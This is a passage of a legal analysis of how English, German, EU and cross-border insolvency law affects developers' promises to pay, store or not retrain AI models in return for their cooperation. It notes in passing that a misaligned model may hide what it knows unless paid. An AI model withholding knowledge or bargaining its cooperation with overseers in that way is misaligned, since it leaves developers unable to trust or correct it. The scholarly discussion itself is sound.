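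If the developer has only pledged the donation when it fails, the foundation is an unsecured creditor and receives 2 million of the promised 10 million. If the developer has already paid, the money belongs to the foundation, but the evidence needed to show that the model earned it may still be at risk. The scheme relies on people with better tools examining the model's past behaviour, perhaps decades later, and Redwood Research makes the foundation responsible for making sure that somebody stores the weights, important conversations and records of the model's actions. If those records exist only on the developer's servers, a liquidator may wipe them.

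The foundation should therefore regularly receive copies of the records, with users' personal data removed where possible. The contract should also cover what happens if the checks become impossible, for example by having an arbitrator decide based on the surviving evidence.

Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), which grew out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, suggests that the developer sign a separate contract with each of several people. Each person publicly recommends that AIs work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay that person if the models comply and would spend the money acceptably. The contract should be enforceable because both sides take on obligations. Each person then promises the model to spend the payment, or any court settlement, as the model asks. No court would enforce this promise, so the model suggests people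 it trusts, preferably from several countries.

One advantage in an insolvency is that each person can claim a debt owed to them personally, without having to prove that a broken promise to a model caused them a loss. But spreading the money among ten people protects the model only against dishonest or unlucky individuals. If the developer owes each of them 1 million and becomes insolvent, and creditors receive 20% of what they are owed, each person receives 200,000.

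The money is still at risk after the developer has paid, because it belongs to the individual. If they go bankrupt, their creditors can take it, and if they die, it passes to their heirs. These risks grow with time, and one commenter on the proposal thought payment should wait until society can reliably detect rogue AIs, which may be decades away. Another commenter suggested giving the money to an escrow agent and having the trusted people act only as judges. The judges would then not be tempted to keep the money, and if the agent held it on trust, the judges' creditors could not take it. The commenter conceded that the developer would have to find the money at once, which makes the developer less likely to agree.

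Early payment is the main benefit for this purpose. Nardo has come to think that credibility depends mostly on the character of particular people and less on legal mechanisms. That may be right when a solvent developer is tempted to break its word, but in an insolvency, honesty does not change the dividend on an unsecured claim.

### English trusts and the missing beneficiary

When property is held on trust, the trustee legally owns it but has to use it for the beneficiaries. Mondaq's *Restructuring and Insolvency and the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* confirms that digital assets held on trust fall outside the estate, and the same is true of money.

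An English company can make itself the trustee of its own money. In *Re Kayford* (1975), a struggling mail-order company put its customers' advance payments into a separate bank account until it had delivered their goods. When the company went into liquidation, the judge held that the money in the account belonged to the customers. A developer could open a similar account for a model, but an independent trustee is safer, because a company short of cash may spend the money in an account it controls.

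Since the early nineteenth century, English courts have insisted that a private trust needs a beneficiary who can ask a court to enforce it. The beneficiary can be a person or a company, but not a model. If the developer simply declared a trust of 10 million "for Claude", the trust would almost certainly fail. The trustee would then hold the money for the developer, and it would go to the developer's creditors.

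An old exception allows some trusts for animals, even though animals cannot sue the trustees. In *Re Dean* (1889), the judge upheld a gift of £750 a year for up to 50 years to look after a dead man's horses and hounds. A model is more like an animal than a shareholder, but later courts have refused to extend the exception to new purposes, so it would be reckless to rely on it to protect 10 million.

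*Re Denley* (1969) offers a better chance. The judge upheld a trust of a sports ground because a company's employees could use the ground and could therefore go to court to enforce the trust. A trust to keep a model running for a defined group of researchers or users might be valid on the same basis. However, those people could enforce only their own interest in using the model, and might not mind if somebody retrained it.

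The parties can avoid the problem by making a company the beneficiary, or by paying the money to that company outright. A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders, and its constitution can state that it exists to look after particular models. Members can normally change the constitution by a 75 percent vote, so the constitution should make that clause harder to amend. The developer should not be a member, because its liquidator would control its vote if it became insolvent.

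A charity also has the advantage of a public regulator, which can act against trustees who misuse its money. The welfare of AI models is not on the statutory list of charitable purposes, although animal welfare is. Preserving old models for research would be more likely to qualify, as a way of advancing education. But a charity has to benefit the public, so its trustees could not spend the money on whatever the model requested. They could honour a request to support animal welfare, but not a request to run copies of the model for its own enjoyment. A Jersey trust is another option, because Jersey law allows trusts for non-charitable purposes if someone is appointed to enforce them.

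### Security over money and weights

If the developer does not want to hand over the money yet, it can give the representative security over it. Suppose it puts 10 million in a blocked bank account and grants the representative a fixed charge, which prevents the developer from using the account without consent. The developer must register the charge at Companies House within 21 days, or the charge is void against a liquidator, an English administrator and other creditors. If the checks have verified the model's cooperation, the representative collects the full 10 million from the account in the insolvency, instead of a 2 million dividend.

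Security gives a claim priority but does not increase its amount. The representative may struggle to prove that it lost anything when the developer stopped storing a model, and a charge would not solve that problem. The deed should therefore secure a fixed debt, such as the payment for cooperation or a storage fund that falls due on a stated date.

Security over the weights protects the model even less. A secured lender wants to sell the asset and keep the proceeds, whereas the representative wants to prevent anyone from deleting the weights. During an administration, the representative would also need consent or the court's permission to enforce the charge. The court could allow the administrator to sell the asset and pay the representative its value, so the model could go to a buyer even if the representative held a charge over its copyright.

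### German trusts and foundations

Section 47 of the German Insolvency Code lets owners take their property out of the estate ("segregation" in Schultze & Braun's translation) instead of claiming alongside the creditors. Ordinary property law determines who owns what. If the insolvency administrator sells the representative's disk without authority, section 48 lets the representative claim the price, provided the buyer still owes it or the money is still identifiable in the estate.

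English law divides ownership between a trustee and a beneficiary, but a German trustee (*Treuhänder*) is the full owner and owes the other party only contractual duties. If a developer merely agrees to hold some of its own money for a representative, the money therefore stays in the insolvent estate. German courts generally protect the money only if the developer has transferred it to somebody else, so the *Kayford* account would probably fail in Germany.

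Transferring the money to a trustee who manages it only for the developer does not help either. This arrangement is a mandate, which ends when the insolvency proceedings open, and the insolvency administrator can then demand the money. German employers solve this with a double-sided trust (*doppelseitige Treuhand*), mainly for pensions and for wages that older employees have earned but will receive later. The trustee manages the money for the employer and also holds it as security for the employees. If the employer becomes insolvent, the management arrangement ends but the security remains. The Federal Labour Court upheld such a structure in 2013.

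A representative could take the employees' place. The trustee would pay the 10 million from the fund once the checkers had verified the model's cooperation, and would return any surplus to the estate. Under section 52, the representative could claim any shortfall as an unsecured creditor. As in England, the fund secures only what the developer owes.

A civil-law foundation (*rechtsfähige Stiftung*) gives a model more complete protection. It is a legal person with assets and a purpose but no owners or members, and it does not need a beneficiary. Its purpose can be almost anything lawful that does not endanger the public good, so "to preserve the weights of these models and act in their interests" should be acceptable in principle. A state authority supervises the foundation, and its board can change the purpose only under strict conditions. These safeguards partly provide the legal recourse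 against disloyal trustees that Redwood Research wants.

The founder needs to word the foundation's purpose carefully, because German lawyers generally reject foundations that exist only to maintain their own property. A foundation that only stored its own set of weights might look like one. Giving researchers access to the weights, or spending money on the model's wishes, would give the foundation a purpose beyond its own assets. The founder can also choose a foundation that uses up its capital over a fixed period of at least ten years, which suits a 20-year storage promise.

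The foundation comes into existence only when the authority recognises it, and the founder can withdraw until then. If the developer became insolvent before recognition, its insolvency administrator would probably try to withdraw. A developer that needs to act quickly should therefore pay the money to an existing foundation.

### How the estate can recover a transfer

In England, a liquidator or administrator can use section 238 of the Insolvency Act 1986 to challenge a transfer that keeps money from creditors, if it was a gift or a sale for much less than the asset was worth. The company must have made the transfer in the two years before the insolvency, and must have been unable to pay its debts at the time or have become unable to because of it. The court will not undo the transfer if the company acted in good faith to carry on its business and had reasonable grounds for believing that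 the transfer would benefit it.

Section 423 has no two-year limit and does not require the company to have been insolvent. It covers gifts and undervalue transfers that a company made to put assets beyond the reach of people with claims against it, even if it also had other purposes. This is a problem for a fund whose main attraction is that it will survive the developer's insolvency. The developer's board should record its real reasons for creating the fund, such as persuading a model to disclose security holes, and should show that the company could comfortably pay its debts without the money. A liquidator would use a minute describing the fund as "protected from our creditors" as evidence of a purpose that section 423 covers.

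Both sections apply only if the developer received too little in return, which the parties could dispute at length. A liquidator would argue that the developer already owned the model and could use its work for free. The foundation could answer that a misaligned model may hide what it knows, so the developer paid for something it could not otherwise get. In *Phillips v Brewin Dolphin* (2001), the House of Lords took later events into account and valued a doubtful promise to the company at nothing. A list of real security holes, with an estimate of what each could have cost, would therefore be much better evidence of value than the model's promise to behave.

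Gifts are easier to recover in Germany, because the four-year period in section 134 applies even if the developer was solvent at the time and everybody acted honestly. A recipient that did not know, and had no reason to know, that the gift would harm creditors has to return only what it still has. A foundation that had already spent 300,000 on storage could probably keep the benefit of that spending. If the developer intended a transfer to harm creditors and the recipient knew this, the period is up to ten years.

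| Time between payment and insolvency | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | at risk if the developer got too little in return and could not pay its debts | at risk if the developer got nothing in return |
| 3 years | safe unless the developer meant to put the money beyond creditors' reach | at risk if the developer got nothing in return |
| 5 years | safe unless the developer meant to put the money beyond creditors' reach | safe unless the developer meant to harm creditors and the recipient knew |

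Each instalment starts its own challenge period. If the developer paid 2 million a year for five years and the payments were gifts, a German insolvency administrator could challenge about 8 million of the 10 million. Paying an existing debt shortly before insolvency proceedings is also risky, even if the debt is genuine. An English court can reverse a payment made in the six months before proceedings if the company was insolvent and wanted to favour that creditor. The German rules focus on the last three months.

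### Paying first in the worked example

Suppose the developer in the worked example pays the 10 million to an independent foundation or company at signing. The developer fails five years later, so the ordinary periods for recovering gifts have passed in both countries. Assume it would otherwise still have had the money, and ignore any investment return. The estate then has 90 million instead of 100 million, and the other creditors' claims are 490 million.

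| Arrangement, with cooperation verified | Paid for the model's cooperation | Dividend for other creditors |
|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 2 million | 20 percent |
| Payment at signing | 10 million | 18.4 percent |
| Payment at signing, but the estate recovers it and the promise stands | 2 million | 20 percent |
| Payment at signing, but the estate recovers it and the promise falls too | nothing | 20.4 percent |

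The model's fund gains 8 million and the other creditors lose the same amount. The loss is fairer to them than it sounds, because a supplier that extended credit after the signing could have seen from the accounts that the company no longer had the money.

If the checks are still pending, the parties have to decide who gets the money if the model turns out not to have cooperated. The developer will want it back, but the right to get it back is an asset of the estate, worth up to 5 million at even odds. A liquidator could sell that right to an investor, who would profit only if the model failed the checks. The parties could instead agree that the money goes to a safety charity if the model fails. Nobody would then have a financial reason to want the model to fail, but the payment would look more like a gift and be easier to challenge.

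Storage is cheaper to fund in advance. If investments earn 4 percent, about 1.36 million at signing pays for 20 years at 100,000 a year, or about 270,000 at the lower price of 20,000 a year. The representative should own the disk, hire the custodian and pay from this fund. If the custodian holds the disk on the developer's behalf, a liquidator can ask for it back.

If the custodian also becomes insolvent, the representative can reclaim a labelled disk from the custodian's estate, but would probably have only a contractual claim for a file on a shared server. A second copy with another custodian costs little. Both copies should include the software needed to run the model, and somebody should test them every year.

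As with a release clause, a liquidator has little reason to challenge the handover of a retired model. For the newest model, the licence should allow only encrypted storage until the model has lost most of its commercial value.

If the money and a copy of the model are held outside the estate, a liquidator can disclaim the deed without ending the model's existence or taking its payment. The developer's own copy remains in the estate, though, and a buyer may be free to retrain it.

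## What happens to the promise when the model is sold

The developer's newest model is probably worth selling, and a sale can defeat the promises about it without any disclaimer or refusal. The buyer gets the weights, but the deed with the representative stays with the old company, which soon has no means of performing it.

### How the weights leave the company

In England the sale is often a pre-pack. Insolvency practitioners find a buyer and settle the terms in private, then sign the sale on the day they take office as the company's administrators. They must explain the deal to creditors within seven days of completing it. If the buyer is connected with the company, for example because the company's directors own it, a sale in the first eight weeks also needs the creditors' approval or an independent evaluator's report. Neither requirement covers promises about the assets, so a representative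 may first hear of the sale when the weights are already on the buyer's servers.

The sale agreement usually transfers only the rights the company has, without guarantees, and lists the contracts the buyer wants. For a valuable model, it would probably also require the company to delete its own copies, because the buyer is paying for sole possession. The company would then hold some cash but not the model's weights, and the representative would have a claim against it for a dividend.

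German lawyers call the equivalent an *übertragende Sanierung*, which rescues the business by transferring it out of the insolvent company. Bitter (2026), in *Unternehmenskauf in Krise und Insolvenz*, distinguishes this purchase of individual assets from a purchase of the company's shares. A buyer of the assets leaves the old company and its debts behind, while a buyer of the shares gets the company with all its promises and so will usually want a restructuring plan to cut the debts first.

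German buyers have good reason to wait until insolvency proceedings open before buying. Under section 25 of the Commercial Code, someone who takes over a business and continues it under the same name is normally liable for its old debts. That rule does not apply to a purchase from a German insolvency administrator, so the buyer could go on trading under the developer's name without owing the representative anything.

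### Why the buyer has to agree

In English law, a company can transfer its contractual rights but not its duties. Replacing the developer with the buyer requires a novation, which is a new agreement between the developer, the buyer and the representative. German law also requires all three to agree. The representative would nearly always agree, so the outcome depends on whether the buyer does.

A buyer can take over the storage promise without costing the creditors much. If the buyer in the English version of the worked example agrees to store the model for the remaining 15 years and cuts its price by the full present value of 830,000, the estate shrinks to 99.17 million. But the representative's storage claim disappears, so the dividend falls only from 20 to about 19.87 percent. A bidder that wants to keep the developer's safety researchers might not ask for a reduction. The ban on retraining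 is much harder to pass on, because it lowers the price by 10 million.

Employees are treated differently. In England, the Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006 move them to the buyer of the business on their existing terms, whether or not the buyer wants them. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *Key2Law v De'Antiquis* (2011) that this applies to sales by administrators. Section 613a of the German Civil Code has the same effect, although a buyer from the insolvent estate generally does not owe wages earned before the proceedings opened.

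A model cannot be an employee, but a developer could put its promise to preserve old models into the employment contracts of the researchers who look after them. The buyer might then inherit the promise automatically. Nobody has tested this idea. Even if it worked, only the researchers could enforce the promise, it would probably end when they left, and the buyer could offer them money to give it up.

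### The steel mill in Newport

A buyer that refuses to take over a promise may still be liable for helping the company to break it. Mrs Justice Asplin reached that result in *Lictor Anstalt v Mir Steel UK Ltd & Anor* (2014), which concerned a purchase from administrators.

Lictor, a Liechtenstein company, had ordered parts worth about £27.6 million for a steel mill, which Alphasteel assembled on its site in Newport. In an April 2000 agreement, Alphasteel accepted that the mill belonged to Lictor, allowed Lictor to remove it, and promised not to sell it. But the mill had become part of the land, so it legally belonged to Alphasteel, and Lictor had not protected its rights on the land register.

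Alphasteel entered administration in December 2007. In July 2008 its administrators transferred the site and the mill to a new company, Mir, for about £57.3 million. Libala, a Cypriot company, lent Mir the money and then bought Mir's shares for £1. This arrangement, known as a hive-down, gives the buyer a company without the old debts. Mir also agreed to be responsible for settling any claim Lictor made against it over the mill.

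Asplin held that the transfer broke the April agreement because Alphasteel could no longer let Lictor remove the mill. She also held Mir liable for procuring the breach. Nobody disputed that the administrators' knowledge counted as Mir's, and the evidence against them was strong. Their own schedule of assets marked the mill as belonging to a third party. They had also accepted an offer reduced by £10 million, the value quoted for the mill if Lictor removed it. One of them testified that administrators usually have to break contracts, and accepted that selling only Alphasteel's own rights in the mill did not prevent a breach.

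Mir argued that the breach was justified, because administrators will get lower prices if their buyers have to fear such claims. The judge replied that a defence available to administrators need not extend to a buyer that knew of Lictor's claim, intended to defeat it and paid less because of it. She also thought the administrators had no defence themselves, because Lictor had a kind of property right to enter the site and take the mill, and the administrators could have asked the court for directions. She did not expect her ruling to make hive-downs useless, since most buyers would not know as much as Mir did.

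### What the representative would have to prove

Hill (2025), in *Tort of Inducing a Breach of Contract (Collatory Case)*, sets out the requirements from a 2024 Court of Appeal decision, *Northamber v Genee*. Applied to a sale of weights, they are:

- The developer broke its contract with the representative.
- The buyer persuaded, encouraged or assisted it to do so.
- The buyer knew about the contract and knew that its conduct would lead to a breach.
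- The buyer intended the breach, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

A breach may be hard to prove, because a promise that "the developer will not retrain the model" is not obviously broken when somebody else retrains it. In the Newport case, the judge read into the agreement a term that Alphasteel would not make itself unable to let Lictor remove the mill. A representative could ask for a similar term, but it would be better for the deed to forbid any sale to a buyer that has not accepted the same restrictions. The deed should also give advance consent to every buyer that does accept them, as Glencore did in the Tahmoor case, to avoid giving a liquidator grounds for disclaimer.

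If a liquidator disclaims the deed before selling the model, the sale can't break the promise because the promise has already ended. The claim against a buyer is therefore mainly useful in an English administration, where the company's obligations continue. A cautious buyer could wait for liquidation, but a new model may lose much of its value by then.

The representative can do most about the buyer's knowledge. Under the House of Lords' decision in *OBG v Allan* (2007), a buyer is liable for inducing a breach only if it actually realised that the sale would be a breach or deliberately ignored the possibility, not if it merely ought to have realised. The representative should therefore send the deed to the English administrator and every known bidder as soon as it suspects a sale. A bidder that has read the deed cannot safely rely on vague doubts about its validity. Asplin thought such a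 buyer must show that it took advice and honestly believed it was entitled to go ahead. Any bidder would know about a public pledge like Anthropic's, but if the pledge is not a contract, nobody can be liable for inducing its breach.

Mir also argued that it had only made the breach easier, but that argument failed. Asplin was referred to *British Motor Trade Association v Salvadori* (1949), about cars whose owners had promised not to resell them. The judge in that case thought that buying a car while knowing of the promise was enough to induce a breach, because an attractive offer persuades the owner to take the final step.

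The buyer's best answer comes from the Rangers case. Lord Hodge thought that a buyer would not be liable if it merely responded to an invitation from administrators who had already refused to perform the contract. English administrators could therefore announce that the company will not keep its promises about a model before inviting bids. If the representative had not accepted that refusal, it could argue that the deed was still in force and that the sale itself breached it. This argument is untested, and the representative lacks the property right that Lictor had. The representative's case would be strongest against a buyer that paid 30 million instead of 40 million because of the restriction, then retrained the model anyway.

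The representative would not need permission to sue the buyer, because the moratorium protects only the company and its property. If the buyer was solvent, the representative could also recover its whole loss. For storage, that might mean 830,000 instead of a dividend of 166,000. But the buyer would reply that the representative would have received only 166,000 in the insolvency, so the sale cost it no more than that. Asplin's judgment does not help here, because she decided only whether Mir was liable.

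An order about the model itself would be more useful than money. Maitland Chambers' *Disposals in breach of contractual rights* reports several first-instance decisions that a court could undo a sale brought about in this way. In *Esso v Kingswood Motors* (1974), for example, the judge ordered the return of a petrol station. Returning a file achieves little if the buyer keeps a copy, so the representative should ask for an injunction against retraining or deletion. The representative could also cite *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858), in which a judge thought that someone who buys property knowing of a contract about its use may not use it inconsistently with that contract. Later judges have disagreed about how far this principle goes, but at most it restrains the buyer and would not make the buyer pay for storage.

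### Buyers who know of the promise in Germany

German law protects buyers better. A contract binds only its parties, and inducing a breach is not a separate wrong. The representative would have to rely on section 826 of the Civil Code, which covers intentional harm caused in a way that offends good morals. A buyer's knowledge of the earlier contract is not enough, because German courts accept that people compete for the same goods. They look for something worse, such as a buyer's promise to cover the seller's liability for the breach. Mir's agreement to settle Lictor's claims comes close to that.

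The claim is even harder to make in insolvency, because buying the model from a German insolvency administrator, who has a statutory right to refuse performance, is hardly immoral.

The claim is more likely to succeed if the managers sell the model before proceedings open, while the promise is still enforceable. If the buyer knows about the ban on retraining and agrees to cover the consequences, the representative could ask a court to put the representative in the position it would otherwise have been in. The court might then order the buyer not to retrain the model.

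### Contract transfers under the new EU directive

An EU directive on insolvency law, which does not bind the UK, will soon let some contracts pass to a buyer without the other party's agreement. The European Commission proposed it in December 2022, and the EU adopted it on 30 March 2026, as PLUTA's *Insolvency Ⅲ* reports. According to the European Parliament's summary, it came into force on 21 April 2026, and member states have until 22 January 2029 to put it into national law.

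The European Union's text requires every member state to offer pre-pack proceedings. In a preparation phase, an independent monitor oversees the search for a buyer while the managers keep at least some control of the company. Insolvency proceedings then open, and the court or the creditors approve the sale.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the text that Parliament approved. Under article 30, the buyer takes over unfinished contracts that are necessary to continue the business, if suspending them would bring the business to a standstill. A contract is unfinished if the parties still have obligations to perform when the proceedings open. The transfer requires the other party's consent only if the buyer is that party's competitor. According to the recitals, obligations under a transferred contract stay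 with the buyer. Under article 31, the buyer otherwise takes on the old company's debts only if it expressly accepts them.

Few commitments to AI models would meet the standstill test. The table leaves aside any national requirement of consent.

| Contract | Would it pass to the buyer? |
|---|---|
| Cloud hosting for the newest model | almost certainly |
| A deal under which the newest model helps with security testing | possibly, if the business depends on that help |
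| Storage of a retired model | almost certainly not |
| The representative's licence to use a retired model | probably not |

Article 30 of the directive might also protect the representative's licence, because it lets member states provide that a licence granted by the insolvent company cannot be terminated without the licensee's consent. Germany's two earlier attempts to protect licensees failed, and the directive gives it a reason to revisit the issue.

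Other parts of the directive would weaken a representative's position. The search for a buyer can be confidential, so the representative may not know whom to warn. Contractual rights of first refusal would also lose their force, because under the recitals their holders should be invited to bid instead. A foundation that had negotiated the first chance to buy a retired model would have to compete for it. However, member states may let the monitor consider the public interest as well as the price, which could help a bidder that offered to preserve the older models.

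Germany may not have to change much about how it sells businesses, because the directive lets member states make the pre-pack part of their existing insolvency proceedings. In a July publication by the law firm Schultze & Braun (2026), Christian Fortmüller of DZ BANK says the procedure can make the move from an out-of-court rescue into insolvency proceedings more predictable. The main change is the automatic transfer of contracts, since German law currently requires the other party's consent. That requirement may remain after the reform. After governments raised concerns about imposing a new contract partner on businesses, the Council of the European Union added an option for member states to require consent.

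German insurers want the government to use that option as widely as possible. In *Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2026/799* (2026), they object that a supplier would have to give credit to a buyer it had never checked, and would probably still be left with its old claims against the insolvent company. States may allow the supplier to leave the contract on at least three months' notice if the transfer would unfairly prejudice it, but the insurers think this is inadequate. They add that mandates end when German proceedings open, so there would be nothing left to transfer.

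A consent requirement would do the representative little harm, because it wants a buyer to be bound and would normally consent. The insurers, by contrast, worry about suppliers that want to get out of their contracts. The German government had apparently not published a draft law by late 2026.

### Evidence from a failed AI company

No UK or German insolvency in 2025 or 2026 appears to have led to a reported sale of model weights. One well-known failure offers only indirect evidence.

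Builder.ai, a London company that offered to build apps with the help of AI, collapsed in May 2025 after a lender took about $37 million from its accounts. Bankruptcy proceedings followed in the United States. It reportedly owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million, largely for cloud services. It built software for customers rather than its own models, so its collapse is little guide to the price of weights, but it shows how quickly a company can lose the cash it needs to arrange an orderly sale. A representative whose model was stored in such a company's cloud account would rely on a provider that was already one of the company's largest unpaid creditors.

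When an AI company is sold, the law protects its users' personal data in ways that it does not protect a promise to a model. US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break a company's own privacy policy. In the UK and Germany, a buyer that takes over personal data must itself comply with data protection law, whatever the sale agreement says.

A legal duty to preserve weights could work in the same way if it applied to whoever holds them. It would bind a buyer without anyone's agreement, and bidders would allow for the cost in their offers. Without such a law, the representative's best chance is to contact the bidders before they sign and offer to take a copy of any older model they do not want.

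## Which country's insolvency law applies to a multinational developer

The English and German rules on unfinished contracts apply only if proceedings open in England or Germany. Anthropic and most of its main competitors are American. A US developer might make a promise through its parent company or a subsidiary abroad. Each of those companies has its own assets and creditors, and would go through its own insolvency proceedings if it failed.

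Whether somebody can drop a contract in an insolvency, and where the resulting claim ranks, depends mainly on the law of the country where the proceedings open. The two parties cannot choose that law between themselves, because it also affects all the other creditors. If their contract names English or German law, that law governs whether the contract is binding, what it requires and what counts as a breach.

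### The centre of main interests

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/848* (2015), a company's main insolvency proceedings open in the member state where it has its centre of main interests. This is where the company regularly administers its interests, and outsiders must be able to tell that it does so there. Courts presume that this place is the registered office unless somebody proves otherwise. The presumption does not apply if the company moved its registered office to another member state in the three months before the insolvency application.

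A parent's control over a subsidiary is not enough to rebut the presumption. In *Eurofood* (2006), a case about an Irish finance company in the Italian Parmalat group, the European Court of Justice held that a company doing real business where it is registered normally has its centre there, even if its parent makes the decisions. A German court would therefore still handle the insolvency of a German subsidiary that takes instructions from San Francisco.

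The Insolvency Service's *Opening of proceedings and national laws applicable under the EC Regulation* explains that the Regulation may apply to companies registered outside the EU, so a US company can have its centre in Europe too. In 2003, when the UK was still in the EU, an English court took jurisdiction over BRAC Rent-A-Car, a Delaware company that did almost all its business in the UK.

Another member state can open secondary proceedings, limited to local assets, if the company has an establishment there. An establishment is a place of business with people and assets, so a rented server holding a copy of a model would not be enough.

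### The EU rule on current contracts

Under article 7 of the Regulation, the law of the state where insolvency proceedings open governs the ranking of claims, the recovery of earlier payments and the proceedings' effects on "current contracts". So if a German subsidiary signed the deed in the worked example, its insolvency administrator could refuse performance under section 103, even if English law governed the deed.

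Some exceptions could help a representative. Proceedings in one member state do not affect security over assets in another. The Regulation locates a bank account by its IBAN, so a charge over 10 million in an Irish account would survive German proceedings. The insolvency administrator could still challenge the charge as a transaction that harmed creditors.

Only the law of the place where land or buildings are determines how insolvency affects a contract to use them. If an Irish developer rented the representative a locked room in a Frankfurt data centre, the German rule that leases of premises continue would apply, even in Irish proceedings.

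The contract's choice of law matters for the recovery of gifts. A foundation can keep a payment if it proves that the law of another EU member state governs the payment and allows no challenge to it. English law no longer qualifies because the UK has left the EU, but section 339 of the German Insolvency Code contains a similar defence that might cover payments governed by English law.

### The UK since it left the EU system

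The UK left this system at the end of 2020 and kept only a short version of *Regulation (EU) 2015/848*. UK courts can open proceedings if a company's centre of main interests is in the UK, or if that centre is in an EU state other than Denmark and the company has an establishment in the UK. Under separate domestic rules, an English court can also wind up any company registered in England and sometimes a foreign company with a sufficient connection to the country.

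The UK version of the EU Insolvency Regulation omits Article 7, but English courts still apply English insolvency law in English proceedings. A liquidator can therefore disclaim a contract governed by German law.

Foreign proceedings no longer take effect automatically in the UK. The person running them has to apply for recognition under *The Cross-Border Insolvency Regulations 2006* (2006), which brought into British law a model law written by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law. Atkins and Bretag (2026) explain that recognition can lead to a stay on creditors' enforcement rights.

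Germany has not adopted that model law, but it recognises foreign proceedings more readily. Under section 343 of the Insolvency Code, German courts recognise them without an application, unless the foreign court lacked jurisdiction by German standards or the result would clearly violate basic principles of German law. Section 335 then applies the insolvency law of the country where the proceedings opened. If a US parent used American law to drop a German-law contract with a representative, a German court would normally accept that.

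### Pan Ocean and the English-law termination clause

English courts are less willing to let foreign insolvency law change an English-law contract. Pan Ocean, a Korean shipping company, had a long-term English-law contract to carry wood pulp for Fibria, a Brazilian producer. The contract allowed Fibria to terminate if Pan Ocean became insolvent. In 2013, Pan Ocean entered rehabilitation proceedings in Korea, which the English High Court recognised. Pan Ocean's Korean administrator then asked the court to stop Fibria from terminating, because Korean insolvency law did not allow such a clause.

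In *Fibria Celulose v Pan Ocean* (2014), Mr Justice Morgan refused to stop Fibria from ending its contract because of Pan Ocean's insolvency. The stay covered legal proceedings, and a notice ending a contract is not one. The model law also lets a court grant "any appropriate relief", but he read this as limited to relief available in a British insolvency, and British law then had no general ban on clauses that let a party end a contract when the other becomes insolvent. Even if he had the power, he would not have used it, because the parties had chosen English law to govern the contract. Section 233B would not change the result today, since it restrains suppliers and Fibria was the customer.

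Other creditors of Pan Ocean later persuaded the court to relax the stay. Mondaq's *Court varies order recognising South Korean insolvency proceedings* reports that the Korean administrator had rejected the creditors' claims for damages. The court let them pursue arbitration in London, on the understanding that they would not enforce an award against Pan Ocean's assets without the administrator's agreement or a further order. A representative could ask for the same permission to establish that a model had earned its payment, even if it could not yet collect the money.

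*Pan Ocean* could also help someone enforce a release clause. Suppose a US parent has deposited a retired model's weights with an escrow agent in London, under an English-law contract that requires the agent to release a copy to the representative on insolvency. The parent then enters chapter 11, the US reorganisation procedure. US law invalidates most insolvency termination clauses and similar terms, but an English court would probably not block the release for that reason alone.

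The representative would still be at risk if it had staff or money in the United States. US bankruptcy law protects a company's property worldwide, and a US court can penalise anyone within its reach who interferes with that property. In 2010 a New York bankruptcy judge held that the Lehman clause in *Belmont Park* was unenforceable, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the clause the following year. US courts have since upheld similar clauses, but under an exemption for swaps that would not cover a contract about a model.

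### The Gibbs rule

Under a rule from 1890, English courts do not treat foreign insolvency proceedings as discharging a debt governed by English law. In *Antony Gibbs & Sons v La Société Industrielle et Commerciale des Métaux*, English merchants had sold copper to a French company that went into liquidation in France. The company argued that French law had released it from liability, but the Court of Appeal held that only the law governing the contract could do so. The rule does not protect a creditor that takes part in the foreign proceedings, for example by filing a claim.

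The Court of Appeal applied the rule again in *Bakhshiyeva v Sberbank* (2018). The International Bank of Azerbaijan had restructured its debts at home, but some creditors owed debts under English law had not taken part. The bank's representative asked for an indefinite stay, which would have had much the same effect as a discharge, and the court refused. According to Peters & Peters, the court recognised that the rule was Anglo-centric but left any change to the Supreme Court.

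Courts in Singapore and the United States have taken a different approach. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) points out that the rule is also one-sided. The High Court has altered a debt governed by German law, but English courts would not accept a German court's changes to a debt governed by English law.

The rule gives a representative a choice. Suppose a US parent owes it 10 million under an English-law deed for cooperation that the checkers have verified, and a chapter 11 plan pays unsecured creditors 20 percent. If the representative files a claim, it gets 2 million and probably loses the benefit of *Gibbs*. If it stays out, it can later sue in England for the full 10 million, but in practice it can collect only from the parent's English assets. Ignoring costs and delay, staying out has the higher expected value if the chance of collecting the full 10 million is above 20 percent.

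That chance may be small, because the parent has to survive and could bind its English-law creditors through a parallel restructuring plan in England. The representative's 2 percent of the claims would probably not be enough to block that plan. *Gibbs* also gives storage little protection, because it preserves a claim for money and would not stop the parent from deleting a file in California.

Reform has been slow. In 2018 UNCITRAL adopted another model law, on insolvency-related judgments. Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK Government moves to adopt new UNCITRAL Model Laws on cross-border insolvency* reports that the UK government did not want to adopt it in full because that would abolish the *Gibbs* rule. The government proposed adopting only article X, which would let English courts recognise foreign judgments at their discretion and still refuse where *Gibbs* applied.

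Some of the lawyers and financial firms that responded feared that even this would create uncertainty about set-off and other rights that financial markets rely on. In the UK Government's *Implementation of two UNCITRAL Model Laws on Insolvency* (2023), ministers promised further work before going ahead. The Insolvency Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes talks with stakeholders in early 2026 about the effect on *Gibbs*, but the agency's plan for the following year lists no work on the subject. Singapore, by contrast, is set to adopt the judgments model law in full, according to IWIRC's *7 July 2026 Article on Model Law Adoption* (2026).

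A third model law could put more pressure on the English position. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group V (Insolvency Law)* (2026) describes a draft under which the law of the country where proceedings open would apply by default. In April the working group decided it needed at least one more session, planned for 7 to 11 December 2026. The UK would be free not to adopt the result. *Gibbs* remains English law for now, but a representative signing a 20-year contract cannot count on it lasting the whole term.

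### Qimonda and the American licensees

US courts can also decline to apply foreign insolvency law, as they did in the case of Qimonda, a German maker of memory chips that entered insolvency proceedings in Germany in January 2009. Its main assets were about 10,000 patents, including 4,000 American ones that it had cross-licensed with competitors, according to the South Carolina Law Review's *Jaffe v. Samsung Electronics Co., No. 12-1802*. In a cross-licence, each company lets the other use its patents, often without royalties, so these contracts brought the estate little cash. The insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, refused performance under section 103 and wanted to sell the competitors new licences in return for royalties.

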